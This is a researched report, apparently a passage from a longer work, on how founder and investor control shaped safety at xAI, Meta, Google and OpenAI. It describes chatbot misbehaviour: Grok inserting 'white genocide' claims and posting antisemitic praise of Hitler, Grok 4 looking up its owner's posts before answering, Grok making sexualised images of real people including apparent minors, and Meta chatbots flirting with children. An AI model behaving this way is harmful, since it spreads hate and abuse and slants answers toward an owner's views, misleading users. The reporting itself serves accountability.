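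On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a passage about attacks on white farmers. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, in breach of its policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not name the person or disclose any punishment. The company promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

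Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to SpaceDaily. Grok also told one user that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour. The message matched Musk's views, so the episode is consistent with an instruction from him, but it is equally consistent with a change made by an employee who shared those views or wanted to please him. A deliberate company policy would probably have been carried out more carefully, since Grok brought up South Africa even in conversations about baseball.

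### Answers that changed after Musk complained

The evidence is stronger for the summer of 2025. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6, xAI had told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

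The New York Times then tested how the edits affected Grok's answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters used xAI's paid API for developers to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with the different system prompts that xAI had used over the preceding months. This is close to an experiment, because if only the prompt changes, a consistent change in the answers can be attributed to it.

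Grok declined to say which side had been more violent when given the May 16 prompt, but named the left when given the July prompt. Several studies support Grok's original answer, so the edit made Grok less accurate as well as more conservative on this question.

By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the data and statistics website FlowingData (2025). Either Musk didn't want every answer to move right, or xAI couldn't achieve that with a few sentences of instructions.

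A version of Grok for businesses, without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of the slant in mid-2025 therefore came from the prompt rather than the underlying model. Musk had said in June that he wanted to go further by having Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and training a new model on the result. Outsiders would find it much harder to trace a slant introduced through training.

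There is direct evidence that Musk influenced one of Grok's answers. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, an issue he has campaigned on for years. The evidence that he caused Grok's wider move to the right is also direct for answers he had complained about and promised to fix. For other answers, the move is consistent with his influence, but there is no direct evidence of it.

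### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On July 8, two days after the "politically incorrect" instruction appeared, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic remarks on X. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised. It said a faulty update, live for about 16 hours, had made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please users.

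xAI's explanation is plausible. Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of hatred, and developers have to train them not to repeat it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed out in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models before November 2022 produced hate speech again and again. xAI also restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers on July 15, which suggests that it did not consider that line sufficient to cause the outburst.

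Musk had demanded a less restrained Grok, and xAI was loosening its instructions when the chatbot published antisemitic posts. The episode is consistent with Musk having influenced that change, but there is no evidence that he wanted the antisemitic posts, which embarrassed him just before a product launch.

xAI still released its next model, Grok 4, on July 9, without the safety report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually publish with a major model. It published one in August. Musk presented Grok 4 himself, so he clearly approved the date, but nobody has shown that he decided to release it without the report.

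### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

Within days, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a political question. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the app showed a search of Musk's account. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and others reproduced the pattern in new conversations, and mentions fine-tuning or hidden instructions as possible causes.

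Willison found no such instruction in the system prompt. xAI said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for the company's or Musk's instead. xAI changed the prompt to require independent analysis. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect political bias in chatbots, reproduces a later prompt that told Grok to trust its "own knowledge and values".

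There is no evidence that Musk or anyone else ordered these searches, and xAI stopped them quickly. But Musk's opinions could shape Grok's answers without an order, because Grok could identify him as its owner and he posts on almost every political subject. The same searches would have found little from an owner who posted less about politics.

### Grok's encyclopedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and that Musk promotes as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), an early comparison of the two, found that Grokipedia's articles on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament tended to cite weaker sources than Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's article on the British politician Keir Starmer included criticism of his record as chief prosecutor that Musk had also made.

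Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked for a pattern across 1,614 American politicians. They used software to estimate whether the author of each sentence supported conservatives or liberals, and defined a biography's lean as the first probability minus the second. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the difference between Grokipedia's lean and Wikipedia's was roughly

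shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology,

where ideology runs from about −1 for the most liberal voting record to +1 for the most conservative. The shift is zero at about −0.3, which is fairly typical for a Democrat. More liberal Democrats moved left and more moderate ones moved right, so the average Democrat barely moved, while nine in ten Republicans moved right. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

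The study also tested whether Grokipedia favoured Musk's political allies. His campaign group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the study offers no evidence that Musk had Grokipedia help the candidates he backed. The general tilt of 0.067 is consistent with his belief that Wikipedia leans left. But the study can't determine how much of the tilt would disappear if Wikipedia were neutral, or whether another company's model would write the same way.

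### The sexualised images

The most harmful episode began in December 2025, when xAI built Grok's image editor into X, so anyone with an account could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had unsuccessfully sued over earlier research, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

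*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. It found that Musk became a constant presence at xAI after he left his government job in May 2025. He pressed staff to make Grok more popular and promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to it. xAI had told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but dropped that rule by the summer. It also released a flirtatious companion called Ani, which was instructed to be possessive and to expect the user's "undivided adoration".

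The company had several warnings. One worker said that requests to undress people were common from the spring of 2025 and that Grok complied about 90% of the time. An X post about the problem got more than 27 million views in June. Safety staff at X repeatedly told management that the tools could produce illegal images of children, and struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI.

Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", internet slang for unapologetically blunt. She is not a neutral witness, because she was in a custody dispute with him and has sued over sexualised images of herself. But a former employee also told The Verge that Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged" (Ha, *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, 2026). The same person said that Musk regarded safety measures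 as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Another former employee told The Verge that many colleagues had grown disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards.

These accounts are direct evidence that Musk pushed for more usage and fewer restrictions. His part in the December release is less certain. No witness has described him ordering it, though it suited his aims by putting Grok's image tools in front of every X user. Nothing suggests that he asked for images of children. He said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok would refuse illegal requests, and that xAI fixed any failure immediately.

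xAI's response was slow compared with its corrections of political answers. In early January it restricted image generation on X to paying accounts, which critics called making money from abuse. On January 14, X said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into bikinis and similar clothing where the law forbids such images. Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app. In June, reporters at *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

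The scandal also brought in users. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings. Clubic reported that SpaceX, in its listing documents, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. Musk's economic stake is about 40%, so he would bear some €185 million of that. The victims' distress affects the company's accounts only through such legal claims.

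Founder control isn't the only possible cause, since investors seeking growth might have wanted the same features. But the largest AI companies also compete for users, and they had kept strict limits on editing pictures of real people, so competition alone doesn't explain xAI's choice.

### What regulators have done

By early December 2026, neither of the two main regulators investigating Grok's images had reached a decision.

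- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on January 12. In October it began deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content, and dropped its inquiry into age checks on pornography after X changed its systems, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. However, British law doesn't let it investigate the separate Grok app for producing illegal images, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains.
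- The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".
- French prosecutors searched X's offices and summoned Musk, who called it a "political attack". In March they told American authorities that they suspected someone had stirred up the controversy deliberately to raise the value of X and xAI, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. In May they opened a criminal investigation of Musk and X (Davies, 2026). No court has tested the suspicion, and the rise in downloads doesn't show that anyone planned the scandal.

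xAI puts responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of making child abuse images with Grok, its first such case, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI on the opposite theory that the company is responsible (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU has meanwhile banned AI tools for undressing people, with effect from December 2.

### xAI's safety staff and tests

Siddiqui and colleagues report that for most of 2025, xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. In early December, just before the image scandal, three senior people who worked on product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. By February, half of xAI's founders had left. Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to work faster. xAI advertised new safety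 jobs after the scandal.

Despite those efforts, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, gave xAI a failing grade. Its reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team. xAI had published a fuller safety framework, but no procedure linked its danger thresholds to release decisions, so the framework didn't require xAI to hold back a model that crossed one. The company's tests for dangerous abilities also lacked any data on whether its models could carry out AI research, which could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have done work that the reviewers couldn't see.

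xAI has also given up a legal commitment. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation, and had ended that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in August 2025 from state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. Since he controlled xAI, the change could hardly have happened against his wishes, though no published document shows that he proposed it. The practical loss was probably small. In general only shareholders or directors can enforce a benefit corporation's duties, and at xAI he had the deciding vote.

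### The case for Musk

Musk worried about advanced AI long before he founded xAI. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because of that worry, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, though he had incorporated xAI earlier that month. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Because the bill would have bound xAI too, his support is better evidence of sincerity than a speech would be, although slowing the leading companies might have helped xAI, which was behind. Constantin reported that Musk also signed a voluntary White House pledge on internal controls and outside audits in September 2026.

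His defenders can add that a person may sincerely fear catastrophe and still tolerate a chatbot's rudeness or politics, because these have little to do with catastrophic risk. But xAI had a team of two or three people responsible for guarding against the kind of danger that SB 1047 addressed, and Musk could have enlarged that team without asking anyone.

xAI deserves credit for publishing its prompts, which let outsiders spot the edits of July 2025 within days. It also corrected most of the political failures within hours or days. Publication has limits, since it reveals nothing about training, and the Post obtained the instructions for Grok's companions from the website's source code.

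Companies without a controlling founder have had similar failures. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The July 2025 posts alone are therefore poor evidence that Musk's control makes a chatbot worse. The image scandal differs because management had received warnings months earlier and xAI kept selling access to the image tool after the harm was public.

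## Does founder control at Meta and Google have the same effects?

Musk controls both X and xAI, so the evidence from those companies can't show whether another founder with the same voting power would act the same way. Meta and Google allow a comparison. Mark Zuckerberg is an *active controller*, meaning that he holds most of Meta's votes and also runs the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin are closer to *passive controllers*, who keep the deciding votes but leave most decisions to hired managers.

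### Zuckerberg and the cosmetic surgery filters

The clearest case of Zuckerberg overruling his staff concerns camera filters that imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery. Meta had temporarily banned them, and in November 2019 a design executive proposed keeping them off Facebook and Instagram because mental health experts worried about their effects. According to court papers described by Silicon Republic, the executive's colleagues all supported the idea until one reported that Zuckerberg doubted the filters did real harm. Staff planned to meet about the proposal on April 2, 2020. The day before, Zuckerberg rejected it by email and told them to lift the ban, and the meeting never took place.

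The veto became public in November 2023 as an allegation in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, according to The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms*. Later that month, Fortune (2023) reported that a separate lawsuit by more than 30 states made the same allegation. In February 2026 Zuckerberg defended the decision before a jury in Los Angeles. He had called removing the filters "paternalistic", according to WYSU's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg questioned on Meta's under-13 users and usage goals* reports his testimony that Meta let people use such filters but chose not to recommend them or create its own. So he accepted part of his staff's advice.

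This is direct evidence that Zuckerberg used his power against a safety measure. How much harm followed is less certain, because nobody can observe how the same teenagers would have fared under a permanent ban.

The Massachusetts complaint also alleges that he ignored requests from top executives to invest more in teenagers' well-being, according to The Hill. An unanswered request is weaker evidence than a veto, since he may have had other reasons for not replying.

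### What the child-safety trials established

On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about how safe its platforms were for children. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a woman who had started using Instagram at nine. It awarded her $6 million and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta, according to Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026). In August, the New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people (Scripps News, *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health*, 2026).

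The Los Angeles jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, but their verdict was against the companies. In 2024, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed claims against Zuckerberg personally, ruling that controlling a company does not by itself make someone liable for what it does.

The same judge presided over a larger trial in Oakland that August, which produced the most direct testimony about Zuckerberg's role. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, said that product designs changed only if Zuckerberg ordered it: "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months." Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) also reports that Béjar conceded under cross-examination that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, some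 of whom he thought well qualified. He also conceded that in his second period there, from 2019 to 2021, he was an outside contractor and did not work directly with Zuckerberg.

Meta settled after about a week, before Zuckerberg could testify. It agreed to pay $17 billion, cap children's daily time on its apps, stop notifications during school hours and check users' ages more strictly (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The payment equals about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Zuckerberg has a 13.5% economic stake, so he bears about $2.3 billion of the payment and the other shareholders bear $14.7 billion.

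The settlement fits the prediction that a founder nobody can overrule will change course only under pressure from courts or regulators. However, it doesn't establish that Zuckerberg caused the harm, and Meta had already introduced separate accounts for teenagers. Bansal (2026), in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, quotes a trial lawyer who thought Zuckerberg's testimony supported Meta's claim that it had kept improving its safety measures.

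The verdict against YouTube also weakens the argument against founder control. Hired managers run YouTube, but it had similar features, such as autoplay. Advertising gives any owner a reason to keep people watching. The other two defendants, TikTok and Snap, settled before trial. Snap's founders hold nearly all of its votes, so the lawsuit doesn't allow a clean comparison with a company that has no controlling founder.

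### Chatbots that flirted with children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

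No published document shows that Zuckerberg approved those passages. But Reuters also reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that he had scolded product managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

Documents from the New Mexico case indicate that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions even though safety staff had warned that the bots could engage in sexual or romantic interactions, according to a January 2026 Reuters report relayed by Storyboard18. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively.

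Zuckerberg and Musk both pushed for less cautious products, but nobody has shown that Zuckerberg asked for the worst of Meta's chatbot rules or that Musk asked for Grok's sexualised images. The people at Meta whose job was to catch such rules approved them, so the failure was not only Zuckerberg's.

### Fewer mistakes and slightly more abuse

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop paying independent fact-checkers to review posts in the United States and would instead use notes written by volunteers, as X does. Meta also relaxed its rules on what people could say about immigration and gender, and limited automatic removal mainly to illegal content and serious violations. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals under the old system might have been mistakes.

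In May 2025, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, its estimates for Facebook worldwide changed as follows.

| Type of content | Before, per 10,000 views | After, per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 |
| Violent and graphic | 6 to 7 | About 9 |

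Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in March, and the rise in violent content partly to its effort to make fewer enforcement mistakes. If these figures are right, many users avoided a wrongful penalty, but the average user saw slightly more bullying and violent content.

The figures omit much of what critics feared. They count only content that breaks Meta's rules, so they exclude posts that Meta began allowing in January. They also don't measure false claims, which fact-checkers reviewed. The fact-checking programme continued until April, so the first-quarter figures can't show the effect of ending it.

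Zuckerberg presented the decision himself, but his own views may not fully explain it. Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, had threatened him with prison the year before. When a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, Trump said "probably". Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. Neither episode suggests that voting control, which protects a founder from shareholders, gave Zuckerberg much protection from governments.

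### Spending that investors wanted to stop

In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published a letter asking the company to cut its staff costs by a fifth. He also wanted Meta to spend no more than $5 billion a year on virtual reality and related projects, and to reduce its investment in data centres and other equipment to $25 billion a year. Two days later Meta forecast that it would invest $34 billion to $39 billion in data centres and other equipment in 2023 and lose more on virtual reality. Its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. Zuckerberg told investors that patience would be rewarded.

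| Year | Loss at Meta's virtual reality division |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion |

A chief executive whom shareholders could dismiss would have struggled to keep this up, so control did protect Zuckerberg from market pressure, but he still responded to it. Within five months he had announced 21,000 job cuts, about a quarter of the workforce and more than Gerstner had asked for. Meta's capital spending in 2023 was $28 billion, well below the forecast. Zuckerberg still had reason to care about the share price, because he lost money when it fell and Meta pays many of its employees partly in shares.

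Meta's share price roughly quadrupled between its low in November 2022 and the end of 2023. Advertising sales had recovered and costs had fallen, so the rise doesn't show that the virtual reality spending was justified.

A founder could use the same freedom to spend more on safety, and there is at least one example. In November 2017, after Russia had used Facebook to interfere in the US presidential election, Zuckerberg said he would spend enough on security to reduce profits. Facebook doubled its safety and security staff to 20,000 over the following year. Congress was pressing the company at the time, so he may have acted partly to avoid regulation.

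### How one holder defeats the rest

Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes, but a larger part of the votes actually cast at its annual meeting, because some other shareholders don't vote. corpgov's figures for May 2026 imply that he cast about 69%, assuming he voted all his shares against every shareholder proposal. Other shareholders' support is then roughly

support among others = total support ÷ 0.31.

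A proposal that every other shareholder backed would therefore get only 31% of the total vote.

| Proposal at Meta | Total support | Support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay, 2026 | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share, 2026 | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by class of share, 2026 | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on misinformation from generative AI, 2024 | 16.7% | 53.6% |
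| Oversight of how AI uses data, 2026 | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots, 2026 | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Study linking executives' pay to child safety, 2026 | 3.4% | 11.1% |

The 2024 figures come from Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. Open MIC helped file that proposal.

Zuckerberg's votes decided the first four results in the table. The other three proposals would have failed anyway. The child-safety result is striking because the meeting came two months after the verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles. Child-safety proposals had won between 54% and 59% of other shareholders' votes in each year from 2021 to 2024, according to Proxy Impact, which campaigns for them. The 2026 proposal instead asked for a study of whether to tie executives' pay to child safety, so investors may have disliked the method rather than the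 aim. Support was also lower for a 2026 proposal on antisemitism and hate, which got 21.3%, than for a 2025 proposal on hateful content, which got 46.8% of the votes not held by insiders, according to a sponsor's statement on Business Wire.

Even the earlier majorities are weak evidence of what shareholders would give up for safety. Most of the proposals asked for a report or targets, which cost little, and sponsors often argued that better safety would protect the share price. The votes were also advisory, so Meta's directors could have refused the proposals even if Zuckerberg had abstained.

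Zuckerberg's votes matter more in elections for the board. John Elkann, a director who had missed more than a quarter of the meetings he was supposed to attend, won with 82.7% of all votes but, by corpgov's estimate, only 44.6% of other shareholders' votes. Zuckerberg got 79.4% of the other shareholders' votes. They wanted to end his extra votes but keep him on the board, so Meta might well have the same leader, and many of the same policies, if every share carried one vote.

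Meta's shareholders can also bring derivative suits, which SpaceX has made much harder for its own shareholders to do. In 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors agreed to settle one over privacy violations for $190 million. That is much less than the $25 billion that Meta must pay New Mexico for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

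### Google's founders and the decisions they left to others

Page and Brin together have just over half of Alphabet's votes. They gave up their executive posts in December 2019 but remain directors, and Brin has since returned to work on Google's AI models. In a February 2025 memo reported by the New York Times, he urged staff to work longer hours and complained that Google was building "nanny products" with too many filters. His push for less cautious AI resembles Musk's and Zuckerberg's, but he doesn't run the company. No published evidence shows which safeguards, if any, Google removed because of the memo.

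Two decisions at Google are relevant to safety, but neither can be clearly attributed to the founders. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

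If DeepMind had become independent, Google would have had something like a mission body with power over its most advanced research. Page and Brin had the votes to choose directors who favoured the plan, but didn't do so. However, any parent company that owns a laboratory outright can refuse to make it independent. DeepMind also depended on Google's money, and Google had forgiven about £1.1 billion of its debt. Ownership and funding are enough to explain the refusal, with or without a controlling founder.

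The other decision was about weapons. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. According to the New York Times, Brin had told staff that it was better for peace if armed forces worked with international companies like Google, and not only with nationalistic defence contractors. So under pressure from employees, the founders accepted a pledge that at least one of them might not have chosen.

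Google removed the pledge in February 2025. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and senior executive James Manyika wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Meta was run by an active founder, Google was controlled by passive founders, and OpenAI had no controlling founder. Demand from governments and competition for their contracts explain these changes better than founder control does.

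People also disagree about whether the change was harmful. A pledge not to build weapons reduces a company's part in killing but may leave a democratic country with worse defences.

### Does control matter if the founder doesn't use it?

Page and Brin use some of their power every year by voting. Alphabet's outside shareholders cannot pass a proposal that both founders oppose, even if neither founder has discussed the subject with management.

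The founders' votes also protect Google's managers from other shareholders. In November 2022 the investment firm TCI, which held about $6 billion of Alphabet shares, asked Alphabet to cut staff and sharply reduce losses on experimental businesses such as Waymo, its driverless car company. Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs two months later but kept funding Waymo through years of losses. By April 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. This fits the founders' stated reason for wanting control, which was to pursue long-term projects. But their votes may not have been necessary, because Alphabet was profitable enough to ignore TCI anyway.

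Managers may also avoid decisions that they expect the founders to dislike. Outsiders would then find no order from the founders, which could make passive founders look less influential than they are. The founders can become active again when they choose. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Page and Brin joined meetings about Google's response at the invitation of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

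A passive founder may create a different danger from an active one, who at least knows what the company is doing. Pichai doesn't need to fear that outside shareholders will vote in a new board, and the two founders who could do so may not be paying close attention. If they aren't, the remaining checks on him are the other directors, the staff, the courts and the press.

### How far three cases can go

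| | Musk at X and xAI | Zuckerberg at Meta | Page and Brin at Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Runs both | Runs the company | Directors; Brin also works on AI |
| Clearest personal decision | Promising to fix a Grok answer he disliked | Rejecting the filter ban | None in the cases above |
| Products that favour the founder's opinions | Direct evidence for some Grok answers | Looser speech rules, but no comparable evidence | No evidence |
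| Spending or losses despite pressure | Lost advertising at X | Virtual reality | Waymo, with the founders' part unclear |

Musk and Zuckerberg have both pressed staff to make products less restricted, and both have accepted large losses that ordinary shareholders might not have tolerated, so these effects are probably not specific to Musk. Changing a chatbot's answers to match the owner's opinions seems specific to him so far. Control makes this possible, but Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, and there is no comparable evidence that he has used it this way.

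The three cases can't show how often founder control leads to harm. Meta, X and Google all earn most of their money from advertising, and all three faced the same change of government in 2025. The cases also aren't independent, since Meta copied its volunteer notes from X. Lawsuits have made far more of Meta's internal messages public than Google's, which may be part of why Page and Brin look less involved.

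Alphabet may eventually provide a better test of founder control's effects, because Page and Brin have only a narrow majority of the votes. If they sell enough shares to lose it, researchers could compare any change in Alphabet's decisions with any change at Meta, where Zuckerberg would still have his majority.

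## How much power do investors have over safety at OpenAI?

Investors in Meta and Google own most of the shares but can't outvote the founders. OpenAI has no founder with voting control, yet its investors have little formal power either, because a nonprofit chooses the directors. Their power comes from what OpenAI needs. It spends more than it earns, it has relied on Microsoft for computing capacity, and its staff can easily find other jobs. In November 2023 these pressures helped reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive, and in 2025 investors used their money to change the company's structure.

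### Investors without votes

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. By 2019 it needed far more money, so its directors moved the staff into a new company that could take investment, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors controlled this company and chose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning to every investor that it would be wise to view the money "in the spirit of a donation".

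OpenAI also capped what investors could earn:

payout = the smaller of (investor's share of profits) and (cap × amount invested).

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Below the cap, investors gained from each extra dollar of profit just as ordinary shareholders would, so a cap this high did little to weaken their interest in profit. OpenAI said it expected to set lower caps for later investors.

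Weiss gives two more reasons to doubt that caps make investors care about safety. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a product or to win a customer, and a cap on returns doesn't limit those benefits. An investor close to the cap has little to gain from future growth, so it may oppose safety spending that pays off only years later.

Investors gain further leverage by paying in stages, because other investors may take an existing investor's refusal to make the next payment as a warning. Weiss suggests that an investor could demand the early release of an unsafe product as a condition of paying. No published evidence shows that an OpenAI investor has done so, but Microsoft had the means, since it had committed up to $13 billion, owned 49% of the for-profit company and supplied its computing capacity.

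### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, its chair and the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. At noon on Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. The only reason they gave in their announcement was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes beforehand. Brockman resigned in protest, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily replaced Altman as chief executive.

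Microsoft publicly promised to work with the new leadership but privately pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did Thrive Capital, an investment firm, and OpenAI's senior managers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

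On Sunday the board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

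The board backed down on Wednesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but gave up that right in July 2024. Sutskever and Murati left in 2024 and founded competing companies.

The former directors later said more about their reasons. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that former directors also testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

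But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts overlap, because outside directors depend on the chief executive for information and can't oversee safety if they don't trust that information. Still, nobody has shown that the board dismissed Altman to stop a particular release.

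### Who forced the board to back down

The order of events suggests that investors could not have won alone. The directors resisted Microsoft and Thrive over the weekend and gave in only after the staff letter. However, the staff's threat to leave was credible largely because Microsoft could offer them jobs, as well as the computers and the rights to OpenAI's technology that they would need to continue their work.

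A mass departure would also have defeated the board's purpose. The nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff, while the same people built the same technology at Microsoft, where no board charged with protecting the mission could stop them.

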